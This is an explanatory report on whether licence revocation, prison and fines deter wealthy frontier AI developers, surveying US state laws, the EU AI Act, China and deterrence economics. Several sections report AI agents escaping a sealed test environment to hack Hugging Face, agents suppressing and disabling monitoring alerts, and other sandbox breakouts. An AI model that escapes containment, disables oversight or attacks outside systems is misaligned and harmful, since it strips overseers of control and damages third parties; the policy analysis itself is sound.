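# Licence revocation, prison and fines as deterrents for wealthy frontier AI developers

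## What are licence sanctions, and how are they supposed to deter?

A licence sanction is a penalty that takes away permission. The government forbids an activity to anyone without a licence, as it commonly does with banking, air travel and making medicines, and can suspend or revoke the licence of a company that breaks the conditions. Since 2023, researchers, two US senators and the head of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, have proposed similar licensing for frontier models. These are the most capable general-purpose AI models, and laws often define them by the amount of computation used to train them, for example more than 10^26 operations. Companies that train them are called frontier developers, and the best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

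The case for using licences as a punishment rests on how rich frontier AI developers have become. A fine that would ruin a small firm may be a minor cost to them, so some people who want them to take more care look instead to revoking their right to build or sell models, or imprisoning the people responsible. It is fairly obvious that these sanctions would hurt more than a fine, but much less obvious that they would prevent more harm, since a threat only works on a company that believes it, and a government may be reluctant to shut down a service that millions of people use.

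### Training, internal use and release

*Licensing Frontier AI Development* (Smith, 2024) divides the making of a frontier model into hardware, training and deployment. The developer needs thousands of specialised chips in one place, which it either owns or rents from a cloud company such as Microsoft, Google or Amazon. At the start of training, the model is a structure filled with random numbers and can do nothing. It acquires its abilities by processing an enormous quantity of data, typically over several months. In deployment, the developer usually keeps the model on servers it controls and gives customers access through a website or software interface. Some developers instead publish the whole model for anyone to download, and cannot then recall it.

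The period between training and release matters a good deal for sanctions. Developers test new models on paid outsiders and use them in their own work before the public sees them. Some models may never go on sale, because the developer would rather use them to produce something else it can sell. So a model can do damage, leak or be stolen while it is still officially a research project.

A government could require permission at more than one of these points. A development licence is official permission, required in advance, to train frontier models, and a deployment licence is the equivalent for releasing a model or putting it to use. In Smith's example, Microsoft would need a licence for the data centre, and OpenAI would need a development licence to train a model there and then, once the model was finished, a deployment licence to offer it to customers. Alternatively, one licence could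 cover everything, with conditions that apply from the first day of training, or the government could license only deployment and refuse to license any model whose training had been careless.

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) contains the fullest early discussion of whether to require a licence for developing a model or only for deploying it. The paper compares a deployment licence to the approval a drug needs before it goes on sale, and argues that this may be inadequate by itself for models that could cause large-scale harm, because a model could still be stolen, leaked or used internally. Other industries less often require permission at the development stage, but the paper gives some precedents. In the United States, an experimental aircraft needs a special certificate before anyone may test it, and most people who hold certain dangerous germs and toxins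 must register with the government and submit to inspections.

If the law defines "deployment" as public release only, a developer that lost its deployment licence could keep using the same model in-house, perhaps to build the next one. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal modelled on the US aviation regulator's approval of aircraft types, would require authorisation before training as well as certification before release, but it still lists unauthorised internal use first among the scheme's main difficulties.

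Anderljung and colleagues note that a government could license either an activity or the developer carrying it out. Withdrawing permission for a single model removes one product, and the developer can go back to selling the previous version, whereas withdrawing the developer's own licence may end its business in frontier AI. People who speak of "revoking the licence" often do not specify which they mean.

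### Fines, loss of permission and prison

A fine takes money from the company that would otherwise have gone to its shareholders, so in practice they bear the cost. The company carries on as before unless the fine is large enough to threaten its survival.

A regulator can restrict or remove a company's permission to do something. A mild restriction might let a developer keep selling a model, but only to certain customers or with extra safeguards. Suspension withdraws permission, for one model or a whole company, until stated conditions are met. Revocation withdraws a licence with no date for its return. A government can also shut someone out of a business that needs no licence. Anderljung and colleagues give the example of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, the stock market regulator, which can bar individuals from serving as directors or officers of listed companies.

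A custodial penalty is a prison sentence for an individual. It requires a criminal offence and a particular person whom a court can convict of it. The second requirement is hard to meet in a company where hundreds of people contribute to each model.

*Frontier AI Regulation* covers fines, loss of market access and prison, roughly in order of severity. Anderljung and colleagues expect heavy fines to give companies a strong incentive to comply, and would keep denial of market access and "more severe penalties" for the worst cases. Prison appears only in a footnote, which cites the sentences that American courts already impose for insider trading and securities fraud. Their example of a worst case sets a high bar. In it, a company repeatedly releases models that help cybercriminals cause billions of dollars in damage, while breaking mandatory standards and ignoring explicit instructions from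 its regulator.

Alphabet's income shows why people doubt that fines are enough. The company, which owns Google, made an operating income of $40.58 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $440 million a day, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). A $100 million fine would put most start-ups out of business, but Alphabet makes that much in roughly five and a half hours.

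Anthropic is wealthy in a different way. Business Standard's *Anthropic makes a $1.8 trillion debut* reports that the company was worth $1.8 trillion at the end of its first day of public trading in November 2026. *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation* (Bhuiyan, 2026) gives a lower value for the same close, probably because the higher figure is "fully diluted", meaning that it includes shares the company has promised but not yet issued. Anthropic raised about $107 billion from the offering and a simultaneous private share sale, and the same $100 million fine would take less than a thousandth of that.

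But Business Standard also reports doubts about whether Anthropic can earn consistent profits, and commitments of nearly $900 billion for computing. If Alphabet lost permission to sell frontier models, it could support itself for some time with search advertising. A company that sells little besides frontier models would presumably lose most of its income while still owing much of the money for its data centres. Two developers that could both easily pay the same fine might therefore respond quite differently to the same suspension.

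### Deterrence

Deterrence prevents harmful conduct by making people fear the penalty, whether they work at the punished firm or at other firms. To work, that fear has to influence the people who decide whether to delay a release, pay for another round of tests or report an accident, and it has to be present when they decide.

On the usual account, deterrence depends on how likely the punishment is, how severe it is, and how soon it comes. The expected sanction is the size of a penalty multiplied by the probability that it will be imposed. Suppose a developer can gain $50 million in early sales by skipping a month of safety tests, and the fine for doing so is $200 million. If the regulator catches and fines one such developer in ten, the expected sanction is $20 million, and a company that cares only about money will skip the tests. If the regulator caught and fined half of the offenders,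 or the legislature raised the fine to $1 billion, the expected sanction would be $100 million and the same company would run the tests.

Raising the maximum penalty and catching more offenders are equivalent in theory, but they require different resources. A legislature can raise a penalty quickly, but that does not give regulators the expert inspectors, information or powers they need to detect violations. Anderljung and colleagues stress that every enforcement measure depends on adequate information, and they suggest that regulators may need powers to demand documents, visit sites and require audits.

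The probability of a penalty also depends on whether the authority is willing to impose it after catching the offender. A threat is credible if the company believes the authority would carry it out, and a more severe penalty can be less credible. Executives may believe that a regulator who would readily fine them would never close them down. If so, the expected sanction from revocation could be smaller than that from a modest fine.

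Speed gets less attention than it should, given that Smith suggests it may be the most important attribute of a body that regulates AI, because the technology moves so quickly. A company fined after years of investigation and appeal may have retired the model long before, and the executive who approved its release may have left and kept the bonus. A suspension can in principle start on the day the regulator orders it, although courts may delay or block it.

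Unlike an ordinary fine, loss of permission and prison stay severe as a company gets richer. A fixed fine weighs less on a company as it grows. A month's suspension costs roughly what the company would have earned from its models in that month, so the penalty grows with the business without any change to the law. Prison stays severe because a company can pay its executives' lawyers, and pay the executives more for running the risk, but cannot serve the sentence for them. These are good reasons to think that both sanctions would be severe for a rich developer, but they don't show that punishment would be likely or quick.

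### Incapacitation

Deterrence can only influence choices, and some of the harm people fear from frontier models does not begin with a choice to do wrong. Anderljung and colleagues point out that dangerous capabilities can arise in a model unexpectedly and go unnoticed until after release. The prospect of a penalty may push a developer to look harder for these capabilities, but it cannot make the developer avoid those that careful testing misses.

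Incapacitation prevents harm by removing the ability to cause it, whether or not anyone fears punishment. *Certified Safe* describes a case from 1937 that illustrates this, though it uses the case to argue for approval before sale. An American drug company sold a liquid medicine containing a poison used as antifreeze, having checked its flavour, appearance and smell but not its toxicity. More than 100 people died. The US Food and Drug Administration sent out nearly all of its inspectors and chemists to collect what was left, and the 234 gallons they recovered could not kill anyone else.

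Revocation can work in the same way. If a regulator orders a dangerous model offline and the developer complies, the harm from that service stops, even if neither the executives nor their rivals are deterred. Fines have no comparable effect unless they bankrupt the company. Prison removes one person, whom the company can replace.

The effect of revocation depends on which permission the developer loses and where the model is. Losing a development licence prevents the next model but may leave existing ones running, while losing a deployment licence can leave internal use untouched. Revocation does even less once copies of a model have spread. In February 2023 Meta offered researchers access to a model called LLaMA on restricted terms, and within a week, as Anderljung and colleagues recount, users had posted it on several websites. No regulator can collect such a model as the inspectors collected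 the medicine, so punishing the developer at that point can only deter future leaks.

If deterrence works, the regulator rarely has to revoke a licence, so an unused power to revoke may be a sign that the licensing system is succeeding. Incapacitation starts only when the regulator acts, so an official who hopes that having the power will be enough is relying on deterrence alone.

### The proposals of 2023

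The licensing idea reached the US Congress in the spring of 2023. On 19 April, Jason Matheny, head of the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute, told a subcommittee of the Senate Armed Services Committee that "we need a licensing regime". Matheny was concerned mainly about national security, fearing that large models could help people make cyber and biological weapons, and that others could steal or misuse what American companies had built for harmless purposes. Matheny wanted the government to be able to stop companies from freely sharing tools above a certain size and capability, and to require guarantees of security before deployment. Matheny did not discuss punishing companies in this part of the testimony.

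Revocation came up briefly four weeks later, when Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, proposed to another Senate committee that a national or global agency should license the most powerful systems and have the authority to "take that license away" (PBS, 2023). In his more guarded written *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, Altman (2023) asked the government to consider "licensing or registration requirements" for developing and releasing models above a threshold of capability, together with incentives to comply. Registration is much weaker than licensing because a company can register without anyone's approval. The senators received Altman warmly, but Understanding AI judged the proposal unready in *Congress shouldn't rush into regulating AI*.

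*Frontier AI Regulation* followed in the same year. Its contributors included academics and people at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, though the paper says that not all of them endorsed every claim. Its lasting contribution was probably to separate development licences from deployment licences. The paper is more cautious about licensing than its reputation might suggest. Anderljung and colleagues reserve licences for the highest-risk activities, where there is evidence of possible large-scale harm and other regulation looks inadequate. They thought that licensing the models of 2023 might burden developers out of proportion to the risk. They also worried that regulation can strengthen the companies already in the lead, which is a problem for any scheme that one of those companies has asked for.

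In September 2023 Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, turned the idea into an outline for legislation. The text from Senator Blumenthal's office would require companies to register with an independent oversight body if they develop sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses, such as facial recognition. To hold a licence, companies would have to maintain programmes for managing risk, testing before deployment, governing data and reporting incidents, and the body could audit them. Separately, the body and private citizens could pursue companies for harms their models cause. The outline has no provision on when a licence should be suspended or revoked, or on who would decide. AGORA, a database of AI laws and proposals, lists the outline as proposed and not enacted in its entry *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023).

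By then the proposal had lost some momentum, and it later lost Altman, its most prominent supporter in the industry. In May 2025 he asked the Senate for "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down", testimony that Fortune (2025) described as "worlds away" from that of 2023.

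## What penalties can a frontier AI developer face today?

The licensing requirement that Altman and the two senators described never became law. An American developer needs no official permission to train or release a frontier model, and the bills that would change this are still before Congress. A few states have new laws written for frontier AI, which rely on fines. State prosecutors have also begun to use much older general laws on deception and public safety against developers. The European Union and China have stronger powers on paper, since both can order a company to stop offering a model or service.

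### State laws on frontier models

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers any company that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations, and places heavier duties on "large" frontier developers, which have annual revenue above $500 million. According to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), a large developer must publish a "frontier AI framework" that explains how it manages catastrophic risks, and a report on each new model before releasing it. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries, normally every three months, of the risks from using its models internally. Frontier developers of any size must report "critical safety incidents" to the same office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if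 someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and the state's Attorney General has to sue for it. A large developer commits a violation if it makes a materially false statement or fails to publish a required document, report an incident or follow its own framework. The law sets no standard for how safe a model must be, and a developer does not break the law just because its model causes a disaster.

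*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment think tank, explains that SB 53 leaves companies to design their own precautions and disclose the evidence because they hold much of the technical expertise, and gives officials powers to check. The aim is largely to produce evidence for later policy. A small penalty makes more sense in a law meant mainly to get companies to hand over documents than in one meant to stop dangerous releases.

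California had considered a maximum fine of $10 million, but amendments listed in an analysis for the state Legislature cut it to $1 million. They also narrowed some kinds of reportable incident to those that actually cause harm. Alphabet earns $1 million in operating income in a little over three minutes and $10 million in about half an hour, so neither fine would have been a significant expense for it.

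New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027 and caps penalties at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The governor signed it in December 2025 and signed a negotiated final version on 27 March 2026. According to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*, the final version adopted California's thresholds for computation and revenue but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. The bill the legislature passed in June 2025 had caps of $10 million and $30 million. It would also have given New York some direct control over deployment by forbidding large developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final version dropped that prohibition.

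Large developers must also register with New York's Department of Financial Services, which regulates the state's banks and insurers. The National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* reports that the state has opened its online portal for the law and that its Attorney General announced an AI enforcement unit on 17 November 2026.

Illinois followed with the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which its governor signed on 6 July 2026. Its maximum penalties are the same as New York's, but most of the law takes effect later. From 1 January 2027, large developers must file an annual disclosure statement and may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk or their compliance with their own frameworks. The duties to publish a framework, report incidents and hire auditors begin on 1 January 2028, according to the National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier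 AI Governance*. Illinois is the first state to require annual independent audits of large developers.

One clause of the Illinois law resembles a licensing rule. From 2027, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state unless it has a current disclosure statement on file. But the statement covers details such as the company's identity, ownership and contact information, and no official has to judge whether the company's models are safe. According to the National Law Review, the penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day plus any unpaid fees. A company that ignored the requirement for a year would therefore owe $365,000 on top of the fees it already owed.

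### The Hugging Face incident

The first serious test of SB 53 came in July 2026, but the law turned out not to apply. OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of experimental models in an environment that was supposed to be sealed off from the internet. The models were running as agents, meaning they could take long series of actions without a person directing each one. They reached the internet and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. According to KQED, OpenAI had told the models to hack, but not to leave the test or attack another company.

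The agents apparently wanted information that would help them do well on the test. Mission Local reports that about 1,200 of them found a shared message board and about 700 joined the attack. The attack lasted roughly two and a half days. Hugging Face noticed the break-in and stopped it without OpenAI's help, and OpenAI realised only days later that its own test was responsible. OpenAI made the incident public on 21 July and later called it a "warning shot".

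On 10 August Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing that the hack, in which hundreds of agents broke into another company's computers, "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), losing control of a frontier model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. Other harm counts if it results from a "catastrophic risk", which the law reserves for events on the scale of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The hack hurt nobody and caused nowhere near $1 billion in damage, so OpenAI had no duty to report it to the state, and the state could not fine it for failing to.

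A further category in SB 53, which might matter in future, covers a model that deceives its own developer to get round safety controls. In early October, OpenAI reported that AI agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off. Whether that qualifies probably depends on how much the episode raised the risk of a catastrophe, which is hard for an outside official to prove.

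OpenAI has since asked California to close part of the gap. It wants the law to require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could bypass another organisation's security and expose its confidential information, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. The changes Engadget describes concern monitoring and security and would not alter the size of the fine.

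### California's suit against OpenAI

California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, relied on older law when he sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, the company it controls, in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November 2026. He alleges that OpenAI violated the state's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. He also alleges that its testing is a public nuisance, which covers conduct that harms a whole community or a considerable number of people. Neither claim requires the state to show that anyone died.

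In its deception claim, the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it ran its experiments under strict control and constant oversight. The state alleges that OpenAI instead deliberately left out or removed safeguards when experimenting, and ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had already escaped. The complaint also describes attacks on OpenAI's own internal systems and on those of other organisations, including foreign government databases that held health information.

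A claim of this kind depends on comparing a developer's conduct with its promises, which gives developers a reason to promise less. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, recently warned that many of them are quietly retreating from their safety commitments, KQED reports. The nuisance claim does not have this weakness, because it concerns the danger itself. California argues that the damage unsafe testing could do to companies, public bodies and people online outweighs any benefit to society.

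OpenAI has told the Attorney General's office that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) points out that these are cases the company itself reported, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. The state suspects there is more to find. It accuses OpenAI of answering its subpoenas with little beyond public information, blog posts and redacted messages, an allegation that CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) treats as central to the case. If the allegation is true, an Attorney General with legal power to demand documents could not get a full list of incidents from the company in the months after a very public attack. That bears directly on the probability of a penalty, which is one half of the expected sanction.

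The state is seeking civil penalties of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation it proves, so the total depends on what the court counts as a violation. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two named defendants, they would owe $400,000 in total. If it counted every customer who saw a misleading statement about safety, and there were a million of them, each defendant would owe $2.5 billion.

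California courts have sometimes counted many separate violations in a single consumer protection case. In 2022 an appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for deceptive marketing of surgical mesh, at $1,250 for each of roughly 240,000 violations. The maximum fine under this old consumer law may therefore be far higher than under SB 53, but it is also much less predictable. A company is unlikely to fear a fine that nobody can calculate in advance as much as it would fear a known one.

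California also asks that OpenAI return money or property it acquired through unfair competition and give up profits it gained through the misconduct, a remedy called disgorgement. The size of those profits is unclear. The models that attacked Hugging Face were experimental and presumably had earned little or nothing, so the state might have to argue that false assurances about safety helped sell other products, or that careless testing brought later models to market sooner.

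The most important request may be for injunctions, which are court orders to do or stop doing something. The Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) describes the suit as an effort to force the company to change its business practices. If a company disobeys an injunction, a judge can punish it for contempt of court.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the lawsuit appears to single out OpenAI over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He said the company had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for spotting agents that depart from its instructions, and would continue to engage constructively with the Attorney General. His first point has some support, as Engadget reports that Anthropic's models also broke out of test environments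 and got into three outside organisations, which Anthropic disclosed in July. Even if the problem is common to the industry, the court would still have to decide whether OpenAI handled it carelessly. It has not yet ruled on anything.

Other states are also using general laws, mostly over a different kind of harm. Florida sued OpenAI on 1 June 2026 over ChatGPT's effects on its users. The Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* calls this the first such case by a state. PPC Land (2026) reports that the complaint makes ten claims, including negligence and fraudulent misrepresentation, and seeks up to $10,000 per violation. Florida also sued Altman personally. Because the case is civil, it could damage his finances and reputation but could not send him to prison.

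By November at least eight states were suing OpenAI over ChatGPT, according to the Associated Press. A coalition of 15 states has also demanded answers from the company about the Hugging Face attack, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. One of those states, Alabama, has issued its own subpoena over the attack, which the Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) announced in August. A single penalty may be small, but a developer could face a dozen of these cases at once, each with its own judge and demands for documents.

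### The European Union

Under Article 101 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose AI model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with a turnover of €100 billion could owe €3 billion, more than 2,000 times the maximum for one violation of SB 53. The Commission must show that the provider acted intentionally or negligently, and must let it respond to the preliminary findings. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

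A provider risks this fine if it breaks its duties under the Act, gives the Commission false information, refuses access to a model for evaluation or fails to carry out a measure the Commission has requested. The heaviest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", whose providers must evaluate the models, reduce the risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold, belongs to this class.

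Under Article 93, the Commission can ask a provider to comply with its duties or, where an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk, to reduce that risk. It can also ask the provider to restrict a model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it. Before requesting any of these measures, the Commission may open a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If the provider offers adequate commitments, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter.

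Ignoring a request to withdraw a model is an offence, but the Act's main penalty is a fine under Article 101 of up to 3% of turnover. A very rich developer could in theory pay the fine and keep the model on the market, though this would be a strange choice for a company that wanted to continue doing business in Europe.

The duties on general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025, though models already on the market before that date have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission's powers to enforce these duties date from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed amending the Act through a package called the Digital Omnibus. Its main delay was to separate rules for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as in hiring, and it did not postpone the Commission's powers over general-purpose models.

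Those powers were four months old in December 2026, a short time by the standards of European enforcement. The Commission fined the social network X €120 million in December 2025 under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, two years after opening the case.

It is unclear whether the AI Act would have covered the Hugging Face attack. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and the attack came from experimental models. However, the Commission interprets some duties as applying throughout a model's life, starting with its training, so it might have been able to act. Even then, ordering the models' withdrawal from the market would have had no effect, because they were never on it.

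### China

China comes closest to having a licensing system. Under rules for generative AI that took effect in August 2023, a company that wants to offer a public service capable of influencing public opinion must carry out a security assessment and file details of its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. Officials call this filing, but in practice they test the service before adding it to the approved list, so it works much like a deployment licence. There is no equivalent for development, because the rules exempt companies that develop or use models without offering them to the public in China.

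The authorities can suspend a service if the provider refuses to correct a violation or if the violation is serious. Larger penalties come from more general laws. The Cybersecurity Law, as amended from 1 January 2026, allows fines of up to 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million) on a company in the worst cases, and up to 1 million yuan on the individuals directly responsible. The Personal Information Protection Law allows fines of up to 50 million yuan or 5% of the previous year's turnover. It also lets the authorities suspend the business, have its permits or business licence revoked, and bar the responsible managers from senior positions for a period.

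Chinese regulators have used these laws against a very large technology company, although not a frontier developer. In July 2022 they fined Didi, the country's dominant ride-hailing service, 8.026 billion yuan (about $1.2 billion) for violations involving personal data and network security, and fined its chief executive and its president 1 million yuan each. They had ordered app stores to remove Didi's app a year earlier.

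### Which of these powers is a licence sanction?

| Law | Who acts | Ceiling | Use so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Attorney General, through a court | $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026; the suit against OpenAI makes its claims under older laws |
| New York, RAISE Act | Attorney General | $1 million, then $3 million | Starts 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois, AI Safety Measures Act | Attorney General | $1 million, then $3 million | Starts 1 January 2027, but mostly 2028 |
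| California, unfair competition and public nuisance | Attorney General, through a court | $2,500 per violation from each defendant, plus disgorgement and injunctions | Suit against OpenAI filed 16 November 2026, no ruling |
| EU AI Act, Article 101 | European Commission | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Power began 2 August 2026 |
| EU AI Act, Article 93 | European Commission | Restriction, withdrawal or recall of a model | Power began 2 August 2026 |
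| China, generative AI rules and general internet laws | Cyberspace Administration and other authorities | Suspension, loss of permits, 5% of turnover, 1 million yuan for individuals | Didi fined in 2022 |

Strictly speaking, only China's powers count as licence revocation, because only China requires something like permission before a developer can release a model to the public. Article 93 of the EU AI Act has much the same effect as suspending or revoking a deployment licence for one model. But a European developer can release a model without approval, and the Commission then has to build a case for removing it, whereas under a licensing system the developer must satisfy the regulator before it can sell anything.

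The American state laws contain nothing comparable. Registration in New York and Illinois requires a developer to identify itself. The laws' penalties are civil, so any prison sentence would have to come from a different statute. Governments can also cut off a service without revoking a licence, as the shutdown of Anthropic's models in June 2026 showed.

California is considering stronger measures. In September 2026, its governor signed two laws that regulate the people who audit AI companies but don't make an audit a condition of doing business in the state. Days later, the governor issued an executive order that raises the possibility of placing independent verifiers inside frontier companies and developing a government-verified "kill switch" for AI, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*.

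For now, an injunction is probably the strongest power for interrupting development in the United States. A judge could forbid OpenAI to test its most dangerous models until it had installed particular safeguards, which would in effect suspend part of the company's research while the order lasted. Unlike Article 93, an injunction could cover unreleased models. But the state has to persuade a court first, and it filed its suit four months after the attack.

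## When does a fine deter a company that can easily pay it?

Whether a fine deters a wealthy company depends on how much the company stands to gain by breaking the law and how likely the authorities are to catch and punish it. A driver who could easily afford a $60 parking ticket will still put $3 in the meter if wardens come round often enough. Similarly, the maximum fines in the new state laws could still deter the largest developers, even though these companies earn that much within minutes.

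### The condition for compliance

The usual theory comes from the economist Gary Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1974), a reprint of a 1968 essay. Becker treated lawbreaking as an ordinary choice, in which people commit an offence if they expect to gain more from it than from using their time and money in another way.

Suppose a violation would bring a company a gain of G. There is a probability p that the authorities will punish it, in which case it pays a fine of F and suffers other losses of R, such as lawsuits and departing customers. On average, the violation is worth G − p(F + R). A company that cares only about money will therefore comply when

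p(F + R) > G

For example, a developer could save $30 million by skipping a required test, but if punished it would pay a $100 million fine and lose customers worth $60 million in profit. The developer will run the test if it thinks the chance of punishment is above about 19%, because 19% of $160 million is just over $30 million. If no customers left, the chance would have to be above 30%.

For a company with traded shares, R could be much larger than F. At its IPO price, Anthropic was worth about $1.1 trillion, not counting shares it had promised but not yet issued, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). A 1% fall in that value would cost shareholders $11 billion. Only evidence from past cases can show whether fines cause losses on this scale.

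Under the condition, a one in ten chance of losing $100 million counts the same as a certain loss of $10 million, but companies may not weigh the two equally. Becker showed that if offenders enjoy risk, raising the probability of punishment deters them more than raising the penalty by the same percentage, and that the reverse holds if they dislike risk. People with experience of the courts commonly believe that probability matters more. If they are right, Becker's theory would imply that offenders tend to enjoy risk.

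The condition also does not account for delay. If a company can earn 10% a year on its money, a $100 million fine that it expects to pay in four years costs it about $68 million today.

To set F high enough to stop a violation, a government has to know G, which the company is unlikely to reveal. The government can instead set the fine at H/p, where H is the harm to other people and p is the probability of punishment. If a violation does $100 million of harm and the authorities punish one violation in five, the fine should be $500 million, so that the company expects to pay $100 million, the harm it causes. With a fine of $100 million, it would expect to pay only $20 million. If punishment also brings other losses, R, such as compensation to the victims, the government can subtract them and set the fine at H/p − R.

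If the fine is H/p, the harm divided by the probability of being fined, a company will still break the law when its gain exceeds the harm. That may be acceptable when the offence is filing a report late. For a catastrophe, H would be so large that hardly any gain could exceed it, and the fine would in effect forbid the conduct. But nobody has good estimates of H or p for a kind of accident that has never happened, and an error in either would make the fine too high or too low.

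### Does wealth weaken a fine?

A fine should deter a company run for profit, however wealthy, if the expected sanction exceeds what the company would gain by breaking the rule. If a violation would gain it $200,000 and the expected sanction is $300,000, it should obey, even though both amounts are trivial to it. Fines do tend to deter rich individuals less. A $200 speeding ticket hurts a cleaner more than a banker, because the cleaner has more urgent uses for the money. A company run for profit has no similar reason to care less about its billionth dollar than its first.

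California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for failing to file a required report. If the report would take $50,000 of staff time, a chance just above 5% of receiving the maximum fine is enough to make filing worthwhile, however rich the developer is. But if the report would disclose an incident that would cost the developer $20 million in lost business, the fine would not be enough even if punishment were certain. The developer would then file only if getting caught would bring more than $19 million in other losses. Getting caught might well cost that much, since customers may forgive an accident more readily than a cover-up.

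A fixed fine deters a company less as the company grows because the gains from violations tend to grow too. Avoiding a month's delay, for example, is worth far more to a company with $17 billion in quarterly revenue than to one with $17 million.

In one respect, wealth makes a company easier to deter, because it has more to lose. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analyses "judgment-proof" people and companies, meaning those that could not pay in full for the harm they might cause. Someone with $30,000 will treat a liability of $100,000 like one of $30,000, because they can lose only what they have. In Shavell's example, an electricity company with assets of $100 million might spend too little on the safety of a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage.

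The same reasoning applies to a developer deciding whether to run a $10 million safety test that would reduce the chance of a $2 billion accident from 3% to 2%. The test would reduce expected harm by $20 million, so it is worth its cost to society. Whether the developer runs the test depends on its assets and the legal rule. Under strict liability, the developer pays for any accident it causes, while under a negligence rule it pays only if it failed to take proper care, in this case by not running the test.

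| Developer's assets | Legal rule | Expected cost without the test | Expected cost with the test | Does it run the test? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | Strict liability | $60 million | $50 million | Yes |
| $500 million | Strict liability | $15 million | $20 million | No |
| $500 million | Negligence | $15 million | $10 million | Yes |
| $200 million | Negligence | $6 million | $10 million | No |

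The rich developer runs the test because it has $2 billion to lose. The developer with $500 million runs it only under the negligence rule, because taking care then frees it from all liability. Shavell proved more generally that a negligence rule can induce proper care even from a company that could not pay for the whole accident, but not if the company's assets are small enough.

Governments can require anyone carrying out a risky activity to have a minimum level of assets or insurance, and a licence would be an obvious place for that condition. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, warned that these requirements may wrongly exclude some companies with few assets. Compulsory insurance also tends to improve safety only if the insurer can observe how careful the company is. If it can't, a careless developer pays the same premium as a careful one,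 and the insurer covers the damage.

Anthropic could easily pay the damages for most accidents. The Tech Portal reports that the company held $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September 2026, and it raised another $107.3 billion in November. But if courts valued each death at $10 million, an accident that killed 24,000 people would use up all of that money. The worst accidents that people fear from frontier models would be larger still, and no developer could pay the damages for those in full.

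### The deterrence trap

Fines can also fail to deter a company when the harm is modest, if the authorities rarely detect the violation. Coffee (1981), in *No Soul to Damn*, gave the example of a company worth $10 million that could gain $1 million from a crime. If it had an 8% chance of getting caught, the fine would have to be $12.5 million to cancel the expected gain, but the company could not pay more than $10 million, so raising the fine above that would not deter it further. Coffee called this the deterrence trap. The state can fall back on prison for individuals but, as he pointed out, it cannot imprison a corporation.

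Coffee thought the trap would be common because many violations are easy for companies to conceal and the stakes are often high. If a company could gain $10 million and had less than a 10% chance of getting caught, the fine would have to exceed $100 million, which he believed few companies, if any, could pay. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic took in $100 million every 13 hours. Inability to pay is no longer the usual cause of the trap for frontier developers.

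A legal cap on fines can have the same effect as an offender's inability to pay, because both limit how much the state can collect. If the cap is $1 million and the chance of punishment is 10%, the expected fine can't exceed $100,000, however much the company owns. Anthropic's cash and investments at the end of September would have covered a fine more than 100,000 times larger than that cap, but the state could not have imposed one under it.

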